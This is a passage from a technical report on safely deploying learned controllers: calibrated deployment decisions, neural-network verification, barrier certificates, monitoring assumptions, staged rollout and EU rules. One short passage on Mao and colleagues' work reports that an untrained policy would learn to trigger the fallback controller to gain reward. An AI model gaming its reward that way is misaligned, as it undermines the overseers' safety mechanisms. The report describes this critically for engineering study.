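3. Calibration. The program compares such predictions with the true labels of 500 further policies and calculates a correction, q.
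4. Decision. It deploys the policy if p̂ + q is at most 5% and rejects it if p̂ alone is above 5%. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

In the first stage, the program picks the condition with the highest value of

−|μ − 0.8| + βσ + γw

where μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty, and w is higher for conditions that are common in the stress distribution. The first term favours conditions near the boundary between passing and failing, where one more run is most likely to change the decision. The search needed 152 runs on average, compared with 185 for an ordinary boundary search and 280 to 320 for two other methods. However, the last term can grow to 10, while the other two together vary by only about 3. Late in the search, a common condition far from the boundary can therefore outrank a rare one right on it. This makes sense for estimating the share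 of conditions that fail, but it may miss a rare condition that leads to a serious breach.

### The calibration step

The search results can't supply the calibration labels, because they contain too many borderline conditions. Jang and colleagues instead run each calibration policy under fresh conditions from the stress distribution. The label y is 1 if the policy is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The error for each policy is

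max(0, y − p̂)

The error is zero for every safe policy. For an unsafe policy it is 1 − p̂, which is large if the network predicted a low risk. The correction q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so about 90% of them are no larger than q.

If fewer than 50 of the 500 policies are unsafe, at least 451 errors are zero, so q is zero. The calibration then adds no margin, and the program never abstains and deploys any policy whose risk the network rates at 5% or less. If 100 are unsafe, q is the 51st smallest error among them. The program can then deploy a policy only if q is at most 0.05, which requires that the network gave at least 51 of the 100 unsafe policies a risk of 0.95 or more. Otherwise the program deploys nothing, however low the network rates a new policy's risk. A team using this method should report q and the number of unsafe calibration policies along with the decision.

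### What the DEPLOY-RL results show

In the simulations, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe (3.7% in the paper mill and 5.1% in the chemical plant), compared with 8.6% for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision, either to deploy or to reject, for 88.6% of policies.

The active search and the option to abstain both reduced the share of deployed policies that were unsafe, which was 12.0% without the search and 16.4% without abstention. Abstaining still carries risk because the fallback controller can also be unsafe. In the same comparison, a robust predictive controller of the type used as the fallback was unsafe in 11.2% of cases, although the fallback version keeps its limits 15% tighter.

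"Unsafe" refers to the score, which is not a per-step limit. The violation rate has a weight of 0.5 and the pass mark is 0.8, so if the other two terms were zero, a run could break the limit in 40% of its steps and still pass. In the paper mill, that is 192 out of 480 minutes. More realistically, a run with a violation rate of 10% (48 minutes), a tail risk of 0.3 and a recovery time of 0.2 scores 0.82 and passes.

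A team could correct this by counting a run as failed if any step breaks the limit. The permitted 5% would then allow one bad eight-hour run a week, so the team would also have to lower that percentage, and checking a lower rate takes more labelled runs. Jang and colleagues recommend testing each policy on at least 500 fresh conditions, but even if all 500 runs were clean, the team could conclude only that at most 0.6% of runs contain a breach, or about seven runs a year.

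The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than one might infer from the 4.4%. It limits the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe to 10%. Suppose the program assesses 100 policies and deploys 20, of which 10 are unsafe. The guarantee holds because 10 out of 100 is 10%, but half of the deployed policies are unsafe. If at most 10% of all policies were unsafe, a program that deployed every policy would also satisfy the guarantee. The 4.4% is the share of deployed policies that were unsafe, which is what an operator wants to know, but it comes from two simulated plants and is not mathematically guaranteed.

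The guarantee assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies. Jang and colleagues trained those with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starts for each. A policy with a different design, or one that an engineer has adjusted by hand, doesn't fit this assumption. A company is most likely to want the best performer out of many policies, but that policy doesn't fit either, because selecting it may favour policies that exploit errors in the simulator.

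Finally, the stress distribution has to match real operation. When conditions differed from that distribution by 10%, the share of deployed policies that were unsafe rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only relative to the simulator, and they tested no policy on a real plant.

### Which claims the evidence can support

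An operator can combine these kinds of evidence, for example by using a search to choose conditions for a trial on real equipment. Each still supports only a limited claim:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trial of n independent hours | At most about 3/n breaches an hour under the trial's conditions, with 95% confidence | Other seasons, later changes to equipment or policy |
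| Records from the old system | How often the old system broke the limit | Actions it never took |
| Off-policy evaluation | A bound on the new policy's average cost, or on a fairly common kind of breach | Rare breaches, long sequences, actions missing from the records |
| Ordinary simulation | The breach rate in the simulator | Simulator errors near the limit |
| Search for failures | The policy can break the limit under these conditions | How often the conditions occur |
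| Search with weights | The breach rate in the simulator, if the frequency of each condition is known | Failures in conditions with few runs |
| DEPLOY-RL | At most 10% of similar policies are both deployed and unsafe by its score | Breaches at single steps, the share of deployed policies that are unsafe |

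## Proving compliance and what the proof assumes

Unlike trials and simulations, a proof can rule out a breach in situations that nobody tried, provided its assumptions hold. It shows that every state the system can reach from the permitted starting states respects the limit, for every disturbance within a stated bound. A disturbance is any influence that the controller doesn't choose, such as heat from a busy server.

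### A proof for one room

Suppose a server room must stay at or below 25 °C. If x is the temperature now, u the cooling setting and w the disturbance, the temperature one step later is

x + 0.5 − 0.1u + w

The controller sets u = 10(x − 23), held between 0 and 10, so cooling starts at 23 °C and reaches full power at 24 °C. If w never exceeds 0.5, there are three cases:

| Temperature now | Cooling setting | Next temperature | Highest possible |
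|---|---|---|---|
| up to 23 °C | 0 | x + 0.5 + w | 24 °C |
| 23 to 24 °C | 10(x − 23) | 23.5 + w | 24 °C |
| 24 to 25 °C | 10 | x − 0.5 + w | 25 °C |

A room at or below 25 °C is therefore still at or below 25 °C one step later. The same argument applies to every later step, so the room never exceeds the limit.

If w reaches 0.6, the proof no longer holds. From 25 °C, the room reaches 25 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.6 = 25.1 °C even with full cooling. A single disturbance of 0.6 doesn't break the limit if the room is at 24.9 °C or below, but a disturbance of 0.6 at every step takes the room from 23 °C to 25.1 °C in 11 steps.

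### The network, the equipment and the filter

This controller is also a small neural network, because

u = max(10x − 230, 0) − max(10x − 240, 0)

Each "max" is one neuron of a common type called ReLU, which outputs zero until its input becomes positive.

A proof about the network alone might show that u is 10 for every reading from 24 to 25 °C. It requires only the network's weights, but it doesn't show that the room stays cool, because full cooling might not be enough. The proof in the table covers the network together with the equipment, so it also requires the temperature formula and the bound on w.

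A safety filter can enforce the limit whatever the network does. Suppose the filter is a line of ordinary code that applies full cooling at 24 °C or above and lets the network choose any setting when the temperature is lower. The network's worst choice is then no cooling just below 24 °C, which leads to less than 24 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 25 °C. At 24 °C or above, the last row of the table applies. This proof holds for any network, including a retrained one. Where such a simple rule exists, proving the filter safe is usually easier than proving the network safe.

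*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a similar rule in an occupied house, where a fixed layer blocked thermostat settings below 17 °C whatever the policy chose. This action limit guarantees a setting of at least 17 °C, but the house's temperature still depends on a working heating system.

### Bounding what a network can do

Larger networks have too many cases to list by hand. Interval bounds instead replace each number with a range and carry the ranges through the network. This is fast but ignores how the numbers depend on each other. For readings from 24 to 25 °C, the two neurons above output 10 to 20 and 0 to 10, so interval bounds allow any u from 0 to 20, although u is always 10. If u were 0, the next temperature could be 26 °C, so the method fails to prove that this safe controller is safe.

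Linear bounds avoid this by treating each neuron's output as a function of the reading. Here (10x − 230) − (10x − 240) = 10, which is exact. If a neuron switches on partway through the range, the program can draw straight lines above and below its output, or split the range and handle each part separately. Splitting at 23 and 24 °C gives the three cases in the table.

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases to check, and no known method is fast for every network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore calls exact verification impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, but recent tools have verified much larger networks.

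### Results for networks alone

A standard test for verification tools is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which 45 networks of 300 neurons each advise when to turn. Early tools took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions within the 116-second limit for each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, took about two seconds on each of the first ten questions.

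The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. However, each property covered only changes to the pixels of one image, which is much narrower than covering a controller's behavior in every state. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties on image networks of a different design with at most 76,000 parameters.

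The contest also included networks that predict how to run a power grid. The tools had to check whether errors in power balance, line flow, generator output and voltage stay within a tolerance when loads vary around a known pattern. Of 69 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 62, found counterexamples to six and left one undecided. The proofs cover only loads near that pattern, not a whole year of operation.

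Verification tools can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding is also a problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses rounded numbers. For an important limit, a team should run two independent tools and reject proofs that succeed only by a tiny margin. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

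### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes all the states the system could be in after each step and checks them against the limit. Suppose the server room starts between 22 and 23 °C and w lies between −0.5 and 0.5. After one step, the room is between 22 and 24 °C. After two, the range is still 22 to 24 °C, so the room can never leave it and the proof covers unlimited time.

This result requires treating temperatures above and below 23 °C separately. Interval bounds on the whole range from 22 to 24 °C would treat every cooling setting as possible at every temperature. The computed range would then grow to 21 to 25 °C after one step and 20 to 26 °C after two, although the real room stays between 22 and 24 °C. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for networks in control loops often had large errors of this kind. Newer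 tools use more flexible shapes than intervals and split the starting states into smaller sets, which takes longer.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 simulated systems. The networks are far smaller than the largest ones that tools can verify in isolation, with at most 1,000 neurons. The table shows some of the results:

| System | Neurons in hidden layers | Result | Time |
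|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 100 | all four tools proved it | 0.1–3.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 100 in each of nine networks | some cases proved, some violated | under 0.4 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 128 | two tools proved it | 135 s and 412 s |
| Same robot, robust training | 128 | all four tools proved it | 2–33 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 192 | two tools proved it | 33 s and 3,466 s |
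| Spacecraft docking | 512 | no tool proved it | – |

The slower quadrotor proof split the starting states into 1,024 sets. A third tool succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The robot's results suggest that training the network on whole sets of nearby states, so that it is easier to verify, would take less effort than developing faster tools.

Spacecraft docking is the closest example to this report's subject, because the controller was trained with reinforcement learning and must obey a speed limit at every moment for 40 seconds. Simulated flights looked safe, but in one tool the computed set grew too large to be useful. This may be partly because the fastest permitted starting speed is within 2% of the limit, which leaves almost no room for approximation error. Another tool proved that the controller obeys the limit after the range of starting velocities was halved.

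VerticalCAS, the aircraft example, advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only fixed patterns. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, they proved safety if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration but found a violation if the pilot always chose the worst one. A proof based on a typical pilot would have missed the violation. The requirement also covers only the first ten seconds, although the aircraft pass each other after about 25.

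### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids calculating a new set at every step. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state. In the basic form given by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, it must satisfy three conditions, with γ ≤ δ < η:

- B is at most γ in every starting state.
- B is at least η in every state that breaks the limit.
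- If B is at most δ now, it is at most δ after the next step, for every permitted disturbance.

The system starts with B at or below δ and can never rise above it, so it never reaches a state that breaks the limit. For the server room, B can simply be the temperature. If the room starts at or below 24 °C, then γ = δ = 24 and η = 25 satisfy all three conditions. (The control barrier functions in filters restrict actions during operation, while this certificate checks a fixed controller in advance.)

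For a machine with delays or momentum, B may have to combine several measurements, such as the temperature and how fast it is rising. Finding such a function is hard, so researchers train a neural network to act as B. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains the network on whole sets of states, so that a training loss of zero proves B is a valid certificate. If the loss never reaches zero, it remains unknown whether the system is safe.

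General methods become much slower as the number of state variables grows. In Alavi and colleagues' tests on Lotka–Volterra systems, a standard model of interacting populations, two existing methods took 48 and 86 seconds with two variables, but neither finished within 12 hours with three. Their method took about 10 seconds with 100 variables. It certified a simulated 13,659-variable network of oscillators, based on a power-grid model, in 787 seconds.

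The method is fast because it handles only monotone systems, in which a higher state or disturbance never leads to a lower next state. The server room is monotone, so the hottest start and the largest disturbance give the worst case. One calculation, 25 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 25, replaces the whole table. With a more aggressive controller, the room would no longer be monotone. Suppose u = 20(x − 23), still limited to between 0 and 10. If w is zero, a room at 23.5 °C gets full cooling and drops to 23 °C, while a room at 23 °C gets none and rises to 23.5 °C.

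### A certificate for a building controller

Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, certified a learned policy that sets heating and cooling targets for eight zones in simulated houses. The temperature had to stay between 20 and 26 °C. They recorded simulated states and estimated that the next temperature would differ by at most 0.997 °C between one state and a similar one. If every recorded next temperature is between about 21 and 25 °C, the temperatures that follow similar states should also stay within the limits.

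The reported safety margin of 2.003 °C is half the width of the permitted range (3 °C) minus the 0.997 °C. It is not the distance the rooms keep from the limits.

The certificate has several weaknesses. The largest change in the records may be smaller than the largest possible change. To check that the records covered the possible states, Ziadi and colleagues measured the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour. That distance can be small even when the records miss part of the range. For example, records at 22.0, 22.1 and 22.2 °C are close together, but none is near 25 °C. The argument also requires recorded temperatures between about 21 and 25 °C, but the evidence the researchers cite is that all zones stayed between 20 and 26 °C for a year. The result is therefore good evidence about the simulated year, but not a proof for every state in the range.

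Ziadi and colleagues also retrained the policy before certifying it, putting 99% of the reward's weight on comfort. The paper's main comfort result came from the earlier version, which left the permitted range in 15.4% of steps. They acknowledge that the certificate depends on the estimates and the conditions covered, and that the simulation used idealised equipment and fixed daily occupancy.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

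Even a correct proof covers only the system it describes. In the server room, small departures from the assumptions are enough to break the limit. Except in the second row, w stays at or below 0.5:

| Assumption | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment model | dirt cuts the cooling power by 10% | 25 °C rises to 25.1 °C |
| Disturbance bound | new servers raise w to 0.6 | 25 °C rises to 25.1 °C |
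| Sensor accuracy | the sensor reads 1.1 °C too low | 25 °C rises to 25.1 °C |
| Behaviour between samples | the temperature peaks 0.3 °C higher between readings | 25.3 °C, which no reading shows |
| Statement of the limit | the limit applies to a spot 1 °C warmer than the sensor | up to 26 °C at that spot |

A proof can allow for some of these errors if someone states their size. The room's controller stays within the limit as long as the sensor reads no more than 1 °C too low, because full cooling then still starts by 25 °C. Two sensors at one of the chiller plants differed by 2 °F, or about 1.1 °C, and an error that large would exceed this allowance.

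The disturbance bound is often the hardest number to justify. Next year's disturbances could exceed the largest one in last year's records. An engineer can get a firmer bound from the equipment, for example by adding up the maximum power of every server the room can hold. But a bound that covers every conceivable event may be too large for any controller to handle.

A proof also depends on its assumptions about timing. If readings reach the controller two steps late, a room at 23 °C can rise through 24 and 25 to 26 °C before cooling starts. In Sasaki and colleagues' comparison, three tools assumed that a controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it moves a pendulum into the required range in time and keeps it there. A fourth tool assumed continuous updates and found a violation. The results differ because the tools analysed different systems, so an engineer has to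 know which one matches the real machine.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) found that studies of comfort use incompatible measures, such as degrees from the target temperature or the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants. Proving that a controller keeps one measure within its limit doesn't prove that it does so for the other. The paper therefore recommends stating the limit and reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee.

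### Machines and customers

Proofs of compliance are well suited to machines because physics limits what can happen. A server can't give off more heat than the electrical power it draws, and a room's temperature responds to cooling the same way whichever policy controls the cooling. Engineers can measure that response and put a defensible bound on the error.

No comparable law governs how customers respond to prices. Suppose a shop has 100 units of a product and expects 40 orders at €9, but a popular video could bring 5,000. If a proof that orders will not exceed stock has to allow for the video, no attractive price will pass, while a proof that assumes at most 100 orders assumes what it is meant to show. Customers also adapt to the policy, for example by waiting for discounts once they notice a pattern. Recommendations have the same problem, because nobody can give a firm bound on how a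 user will react to the next message.

Companies can still prove properties of the software in pricing and recommendation systems. A shop can prove that its program never charges more than a ceiling and stops taking orders at 100. Some properties in the network competition require an output to rise when an input rises. A shop could similarly check that its pricing network never raises the price when stock increases. For recommendations, a team can prove that the program removes every item labelled as forbidden, but the team cannot prove that the labels are right.

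### Monitoring the assumptions

Critics may object that a proof with so many conditions is of little use. The reply is that it names the conditions, so an operator can monitor them while the system runs. In the server room, software can calculate the disturbance after each step:

w = next reading − current reading − 0.5 + 0.1u

Suppose the room was at 23.2 °C with a cooling setting of 2, and the next reading is 24.1 °C. Then w was 0.6, above the bound, although the room is still 0.9 °C below its 25 °C limit. If w stays at 0.6, the temperature rises by 0.1 °C a step and exceeds the limit after ten more steps. With five-minute steps, the operator has 50 minutes to respond. A monitor that checked only whether the temperature was over the limit would not raise an alarm at 24.1 °C.

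The same calculation can reveal weak cooling. If the equipment loses 10% of its power, the loss appears as an extra disturbance of 0.1 at full cooling. But the calculation can't reveal a sensor that always reads 1.1 °C too low, because the error cancels when the software subtracts one reading from the other, so detecting it requires a second sensor. No monitor of this kind can detect an error in the written limit.

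A large disturbance can also break the assumption and the limit in the same step. If w jumps to 1.5 when the room is at 24.5 °C, the next reading is 25.5 °C. Even when the alarm comes early, the operator needs a fallback that works outside the proof's assumptions, because another cooling controller won't help if the cooling is already at full power.

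## Releasing the system in stages and checking it again

Because neither proofs nor trials cover everything a system will meet, a company should hand over control gradually and be able to take it back at any point. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, advises operators to start on equipment built for testing. They should then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only after that test in production. From that point, a release could have four stages:

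| Stage | Evidence it adds | What it can't reveal | What should stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: software records the policy's choices but doesn't act on them | whether the policy copes with live data, and how often the filter would block it | what its actions would lead to | late or missing answers, many blocked actions |
| Advisory running: staff see each proposal and decide | limits that nobody had written down | results of the proposals staff reject | repeated rejections that no written limit explains |
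| Partial control: the policy runs some of the equipment or traffic | real outcomes | effects that appear only at full scale | any breach, or a distance to the limit that shrinks with each extension |
| Full control | results at full scale | conditions that haven't occurred yet | the same signs, before the company extends the policy to other sites or seasons |

The team should set numerical thresholds for these stopping rules before a stage begins, because a team that wants to continue can excuse almost any result afterwards. For a server room, the rule might require 1,000 hours in which the temperature stays at least 0.5 °C below the limit and the filter changes at most 2% of commands. The team can set similar thresholds for returning to an earlier stage. CISA recommends setting thresholds for going back to a system without AI.

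### Running the policy without control

In shadow running, the policy receives live readings and picks an action at every step, while the existing controller runs the equipment. This exposes practical faults, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong units or a program that takes six minutes to pick an action when each step lasts only five. Engineers can also test the filter's prediction model by having it predict the result of the existing controller's action and comparing the prediction with the next reading.

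However, shadow running only tests the policy in states that the old controller produces. Suppose the old controller holds a server room at 22 °C, and the policy would save energy by letting it warm to 24.5 °C. During shadow running, the policy proposes less cooling at every step, and the filter accepts each proposal because one step of weaker cooling from 22 °C is harmless. After 30 days, the log contains 8,640 acceptable proposals, but none were made with the room near 24.5 °C, where the policy would keep it most of the time. A simulator that starts from the live readings can fill part of this gap, though it has its own errors.

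In advisory mode, the system proposes actions and staff can carry them out. Their objections are useful because, as at the chiller plants, people who can't list every limit may still recognise a breach of one. The software should prompt staff for a reason with each rejection so that engineers can turn recurring reasons into written limits. CISA suggests putting proposals like these through the plant's existing process for reviewing changes.

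### Approving each decision

Some companies keep human approval permanently. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (Miroshnichenko, 2026) describes such an approval step for holiday lets. The software proposes a price adjustment for each night, and the property manager accepts, changes or rejects it before guests see the price. In the model, the manager accepts with probability p(x), where x describes the night using details such as how full the market is or how many days remain until arrival. Otherwise, the manager sets a preferred price.

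A small property may have only five to eight booked nights a month, so a learner that starts with no data could need two or three years to collect enough. Miroshnichenko wants to start it on records from the previous pricing program instead. Normally this would require off-policy evaluation weights, which correct for the difference between the old and new policies. The paper's main theorem states that the weights are unnecessary if the same approver, with the same habits, reviewed prices in both periods. The prices guests saw would then have the same distribution before and after the change.

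This doesn't follow, because a new policy can change the prices guests see even if the manager's habits stay the same. Suppose the manager accepts 80% of proposals and otherwise charges €100. If the old program always proposed €100, guests always saw €100. If the new policy always proposes €120, guests see €120 on 80% of nights. The paper's appendix confirms this, stating that unless the manager overrides everything, the distributions match only if the two policies propose the same prices. The paper also compares the two distributions statistically and calls the resulting p-value of 0.000 a strong match, but in that test such a low value is evidence that they differ.

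The appendix makes the weaker claim that the old records are a valid starting point for learning. This is reasonable but limited, because past bookings at €100 give some evidence about demand at that price but no direct evidence about demand at €120. In 15 simulated runs of 200 nights, starting from old records reduced the total loss by 6.4% compared with starting from nothing. Miroshnichenko acknowledges that the simulated demand came from a model fitted to the same records, and that the study covers one property, which had two rooms.

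Approval also affects what can be learned from later data. If the manager never approves a price above €150, the records contain no evidence about higher prices, so the first time the policy charges €180 after the company removes the approval step, that price will be untested. If the manager raises prices for a concert that isn't in the software's data, the learner may underestimate how much high prices deter guests.

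The software should store both the proposed and the final price, as it does in this study. Miroshnichenko gives nights with an override a "reduced weight" of −0.5 when fitting the model. But a negative weight in a least-squares fit pushes the model away from the observation. A weight between 0 and 1 would count those nights less.

Keeping the proposals also matters for safety. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed prices are below cost and the manager catches 19 of them. The sales records show one breach, but without the manager there would have been 20. Before removing an approval gate, a company should therefore count how often the proposals would have broken the limit.

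The assumption that the approver stays the same can easily fail. Miroshnichenko considers it roughly true where one person manages all the properties, and notes that staff turnover would require an adjustment. But even one person can change, perhaps by accepting proposals without reading them after seeing several hundred sensible ones. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. A company can test for this by occasionally inserting a bad proposal, which the software blocks if the manager accepts it. If the manager catches 19 of 20 such proposals in the first month but only 12 of 20 in the sixth, the assumption no longer holds.

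Staff can approve every decision when the system sets a price once a day. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and reviewing each for one minute would take almost five hours. For such a controller, staff can instead approve a range of settings and have the software enforce it.

### Extending control

Letting the policy control part of the system gives the first evidence of where its actions lead, but the rest of the system can hide problems. The conventionally controlled cooling units could have done this in the data-centre study. Similarly, a pricing policy that serves few customers can hardly overload a shared resource, so a small trial may not reveal that risk.

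Suppose a power line can carry 80 units and its peak load is 65. The operator extends a new pricing policy to one-tenth of customers at a time. Many of them charge their cars at the same hour, so each extension adds 2 units to the peak. The load reaches 79 with seven-tenths of customers and exceeds the limit at 81 with eight-tenths. No earlier stage records a breach, but the distance to the limit falls from 15 to 13 to 11 units in the first two extensions, so the operator can already calculate that the eighth will exceed the limit.

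Authority can also grow to cover, for example, a wider range of settings, hours when nobody is on site, or hotter weather. Changing one of these at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

At each stage, the team should switch to the fallback controller at a quiet time and check that it stays within the safety limit. Switching regularly also keeps staff in practice, since CISA warns that they can forget how to run equipment without AI.

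### What to record at each step

A count of breaches stays at zero until the limit has already failed. To see trouble coming, the software should record the following at every step:

- the distance between the cost and the threshold
- the action the policy proposed and the action the equipment received
- whether the fallback controller was in charge
- the difference between sensors that should agree
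- the filter's prediction, to compare with the next reading
- the versions of the policy and the filter

CISA also recommends giving the AI system its own identity in the log, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of staff and other machines.

Suppose a server room with a limit of 25 °C produces these weekly figures, from 2,016 steps a week:

| Week | Smallest distance to the limit | Commands the filter changed | Fallback takeovers | Breaches |
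|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 °C | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 °C | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 °C | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 °C | 10% | 2 | 0 |

The smallest distance to the limit is falling by 0.3 °C a week and would reach zero in the third week from now. A report on breaches alone would miss this decline, because no breaches occurred in the four weeks. Dust in a cooling unit or new servers could be the cause.

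Comparing the measures helps engineers locate the fault. If the filter changes more commands but the distance holds steady, the policy is probably proposing riskier actions and the filter is containing them. If the distance shrinks but the filter isn't changing more commands, the filter's predictions may be wrong, which is more serious. If the readings from two sensors drift apart, engineers can't trust the recorded distance until they find out which sensor is faulty.

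These records are useful even for action limits. Clipping keeps every price under its ceiling, but if the share of prices that the program clips rises from 2% to 30%, something has changed, perhaps because of an error in the cost data.

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated policy that distributes requests among ten servers. A simple fallback rule takes over whenever a queue exceeds 100 requests. The paper treats repeated takeovers after a long quiet period as a sign that the environment has changed, and its program responds by exploring more. That suits web requests, which can wait in a queue while the policy adapts. Where a breach damages equipment, the fallback should stay in control while engineers investigate.

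Frequent takeovers can also come from a badly designed reward. Mao and colleagues had to penalise each use of the fallback, because the untrained policy earned less reward than the fallback and would otherwise have learned to trigger it. They also point out that common training methods must discard the data gathered while the fallback is in charge. A policy trained this way therefore gets the least new data just after conditions change, because the fallback takes over more often at the time the policy most needs to learn.

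Alarms stop being useful if too many of them are false. If an alarm has a 1% chance of going off wrongly at each five-minute step, it will do so about three times a day. If real trouble occurs once in 100 days, staff will see about 288 false alarms for each true one. Requiring the warning sign to persist for three readings removes many false alarms but delays the alarm by ten minutes. The fallback must still have enough time to act after that delay.

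### When the policy keeps changing

A policy that retrains every day, as the one at the chiller plants did, is never quite the policy that the team tested. Each version makes a decision every five minutes, so it makes only 288 before a new version replaces it the next day. Even if all 288 stay within the limit, the team can conclude only that this version breaks it in at most about 1% of steps.

The simplest option is to freeze the policy, so that the test results still apply as long as the surroundings stay the same. But machines wear and customers' habits change, so a frozen policy gradually becomes less efficient and its test results go out of date anyway.

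A team can also retest each version before it takes control, using simulated heatwaves, recorded near-misses and checks that the model responds correctly to each setting. The risk of passing an unsafe version builds up over many tests. Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed allowance for this risk among the tests, which makes later tests stricter. For a single test with a 5% allowance, showing that at most 1% of runs fail takes about 300 clean runs. Under their simplest division, the 365th test would need about 1,480. Doing that many runs every night is feasible in a simulator but not in a real plant.

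The third option is to certify only the filter and the fallback, and let the policy change freely. The rule that applies full cooling at 24 °C can be certified this way because its proof holds for any policy. This option works only if the filter stays fixed. At the chiller plants, the filter changed every day because Luo and colleagues retrained the networks behind both it and the policy. A team that relies on a certified filter should give it a separate model and change that model only after a full retest.

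Even with a certified filter, a poor policy may be safe only because the filter constantly corrects it, and it may still break limits that nobody wrote down. Most plants would probably do best with a fixed filter and fallback, plus a short automatic test and a day of shadow running for each new policy. This would be much easier with monthly retraining than with daily retraining. The team should keep the last approved version ready to restore, and return to the first stage whenever it replaces a sensor, a machine or the filter.

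### Official rules and standards in December 2026

European machinery law comes closest to requiring a per-step limit, but according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the new rules don't apply until 20 January 2027, and a 2006 directive remains in effect until then.

The EU regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". A robot arm would break this rule by leaving its permitted space even once, so the rule works like a per-step limit. The regulation gives no numerical threshold or permitted breach rate, since these depend on the machine.

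The same text requires logs that allow authorities to trace versions of safety software for five years after each upload, and manufacturers must keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. It must also be possible to correct a self-evolving machine at any time.

According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must also assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety function in ordinary code, because a learned policy behind a conventional filter may avoid this requirement, while a filter that relies on a learned model may not. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer can't assume that a frozen policy falls outside the term.

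The EU's AI Act imposes wider duties on high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy among the duties affected. None of these is a limit on cost at each step. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Machinery is treated separately. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, which must also apply by 2 August 2028.

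Retraining could also affect which legal requirements apply. Under the amendment's recitals, also on EUR-Lex, a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date may stay there without new obligations as long as its design doesn't change. A significant design change triggers the full requirements, but the relevant recital doesn't specify whether retraining counts as one.

International standards are less advanced. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The British standards body BSI notes that the existing general standards for it don't comprehensively cover AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives guidance on AI inside a safety function and on conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A follow-up with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation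 and will cover both arrangements, according to DIN's project notice, *Artificial intelligence*. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026.

Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners covers operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. They advise operators to define safe operating bounds, keep a way to bypass the AI and limit its active control where no human is involved. They don't say whether the system must stay within those bounds at every step or only on average, so the operator has to specify that.
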